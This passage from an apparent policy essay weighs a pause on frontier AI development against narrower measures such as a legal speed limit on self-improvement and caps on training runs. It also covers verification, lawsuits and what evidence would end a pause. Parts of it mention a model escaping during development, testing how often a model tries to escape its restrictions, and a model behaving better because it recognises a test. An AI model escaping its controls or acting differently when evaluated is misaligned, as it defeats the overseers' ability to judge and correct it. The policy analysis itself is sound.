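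Supporters of a national pause can answer that governments have other ways to slow China down, especially restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This argument supports a delay of a few months better than one of several years.

The results of the consistency test are roughly as follows:

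| Knowledge condition | Does frontier development meet it? | Pause by one company or country | Verified international pause with a gradual restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere possibility | Yes | Fails, since it could also end in catastrophe | Fails for the same reason |
| Scientifically plausible mechanism | Probably | Doubtful if careless rivals are close behind | Passes if verification works and the pause isn't too long |
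| Conclusive proof | No | The version recommends nothing | The version recommends nothing |

The condition that verification works is hard to meet. Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Very large data centres are hard to conceal, but inspectors would also have to find out what the computers inside were doing. Anthropic cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify each other's compliance, but added that such arrangements took decades to build.

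Companies that tried to coordinate without a government would also risk breaking competition law. Four subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI progress, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026). The same companies also face a lawsuit for not stopping. A law that required a pause would protect them from competition claims over slowing down.

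*Pacing the Frontier* passes the test most easily, because developing ways to verify a pause doesn't give a rival the lead or delay any medicine. Inspection tools might help governments spy on companies, but there is no obvious way this could cause 100 million deaths. However, the tools give no protection until governments agree to use them.

### Would something narrower do?

Even if a pause passes the consistency test, Steel's efficiency requirement favours a less burdensome measure that meets the same safety target. Amodei argues that pausing is "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He would instead slow development with narrower rules, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement.

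Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

The wait limits how often a new model can help to build a better one. However fast the research becomes, the number of such steps in a year can't exceed

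About 4 consecutive 90-day waits fit in a year (365 / 90), compared with about 6 waits of 60 days (365 / 60) or about 26 of Anthropic's 14-day waits (365 / 14).

The legal version would therefore significantly constrain runaway progress, while the 14-day version would hardly constrain it. A company could get around either version by making many small improvements, none of them "significant", so the law would have to count their combined effect.

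| Measure | What it restrains | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | Misuse by the public | Harm from models inside the company | Users wait for new models |
| Speed limit on automated AI research | Rapid self-improvement | Danger from a single large training run | Slower research |
| Cap on the largest training runs | Big jumps in capability | Progress from more efficient methods | Weaker models |
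| Full pause | All of these, if everyone complies | Misuse of existing models | All the benefits of newer models |

The most efficient measure depends on the danger. If a government mainly fears that the public will use models to make weapons, a limit on release gives nearly as much protection as a pause and costs much less. Anthropic has done something like this by holding back the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. But a limit on release, like a licence for release, does almost nothing about a model that escapes during development.

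A speed limit and a training cap together would serve much of the purpose of a pause. Developers could still make progress, but slowly enough for evaluators to examine each model. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach a critical level could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research. On that view, a government should choose the least burdensome measure that provides this time, which is unlikely to be a complete stop.

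The case against the narrower measures is that they protect people only if careful work is enough to make the next model safe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that it is enough without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, slower development would only postpone the disaster, and the narrower measures wouldn't provide comparable protection, so efficiency would give no reason to prefer them.

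The voluntary measures are also hard to rely on. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida asked a judge to restrict them. Each company chose its own terms, though the delays refute Giansiracusa's claim in June that there was "zero chance" of any slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still hadn't used the time to add serious preventive controls.

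### What evidence would end a pause?

The Sanders–Casar pause would end once an institution existed, whatever researchers had learned by then. The advantage is that everyone can see whether this condition is met, and a government can meet it without training any models. But regardless of how dangerous AI was, an administration that disliked the pause could end it at once by issuing weak rules, and one that never set up the department would leave it in force.

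The plaintiffs in California complain that no reliable method of controlling AI exists, which implies a different condition for ending a pause. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants licensing rules that require companies to "guarantee" that systems are controllable and safe before developing them. No engineer can guarantee that about a system that doesn't exist yet, so a pause might never end under that standard. As with the EU's hormone ban, it would be better to specify in advance which results would be enough to end it.

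Researchers could gather some of those results during a pause. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the relevant faults, and compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a model tries to escape its restrictions in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. The model would have to complete about 300,000 tasks without an attempt, which many copies working in parallel could do quickly. The result would not be useful if the model behaved better because it recognised the test.

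A pause needn't stop safety research, provided the rules let researchers use AI for it. In one experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and a method that works on today's models may likewise fail on stronger ones.

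A pause, like a conditional ban on superintelligence, would need an exception for research, because researchers would eventually have to train a somewhat stronger model to learn whether their methods still worked. The rules could let a few secure laboratories train slightly larger models under outside supervision, and allow further increases only if the results were good. Restarting gradually in this way would also reduce the risk of a sudden jump.

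With these exceptions, a pause would differ from Amodei's plan to slow development mainly in its default. Under a pause, nobody could take the next step until the evidence supported it, whereas under his plan a company could take it after the waiting period unless someone found a reason to stop. The stricter default is easier to justify if a single failure could be irreversible, and harder to justify if the regulator has too few experts to judge the evidence.
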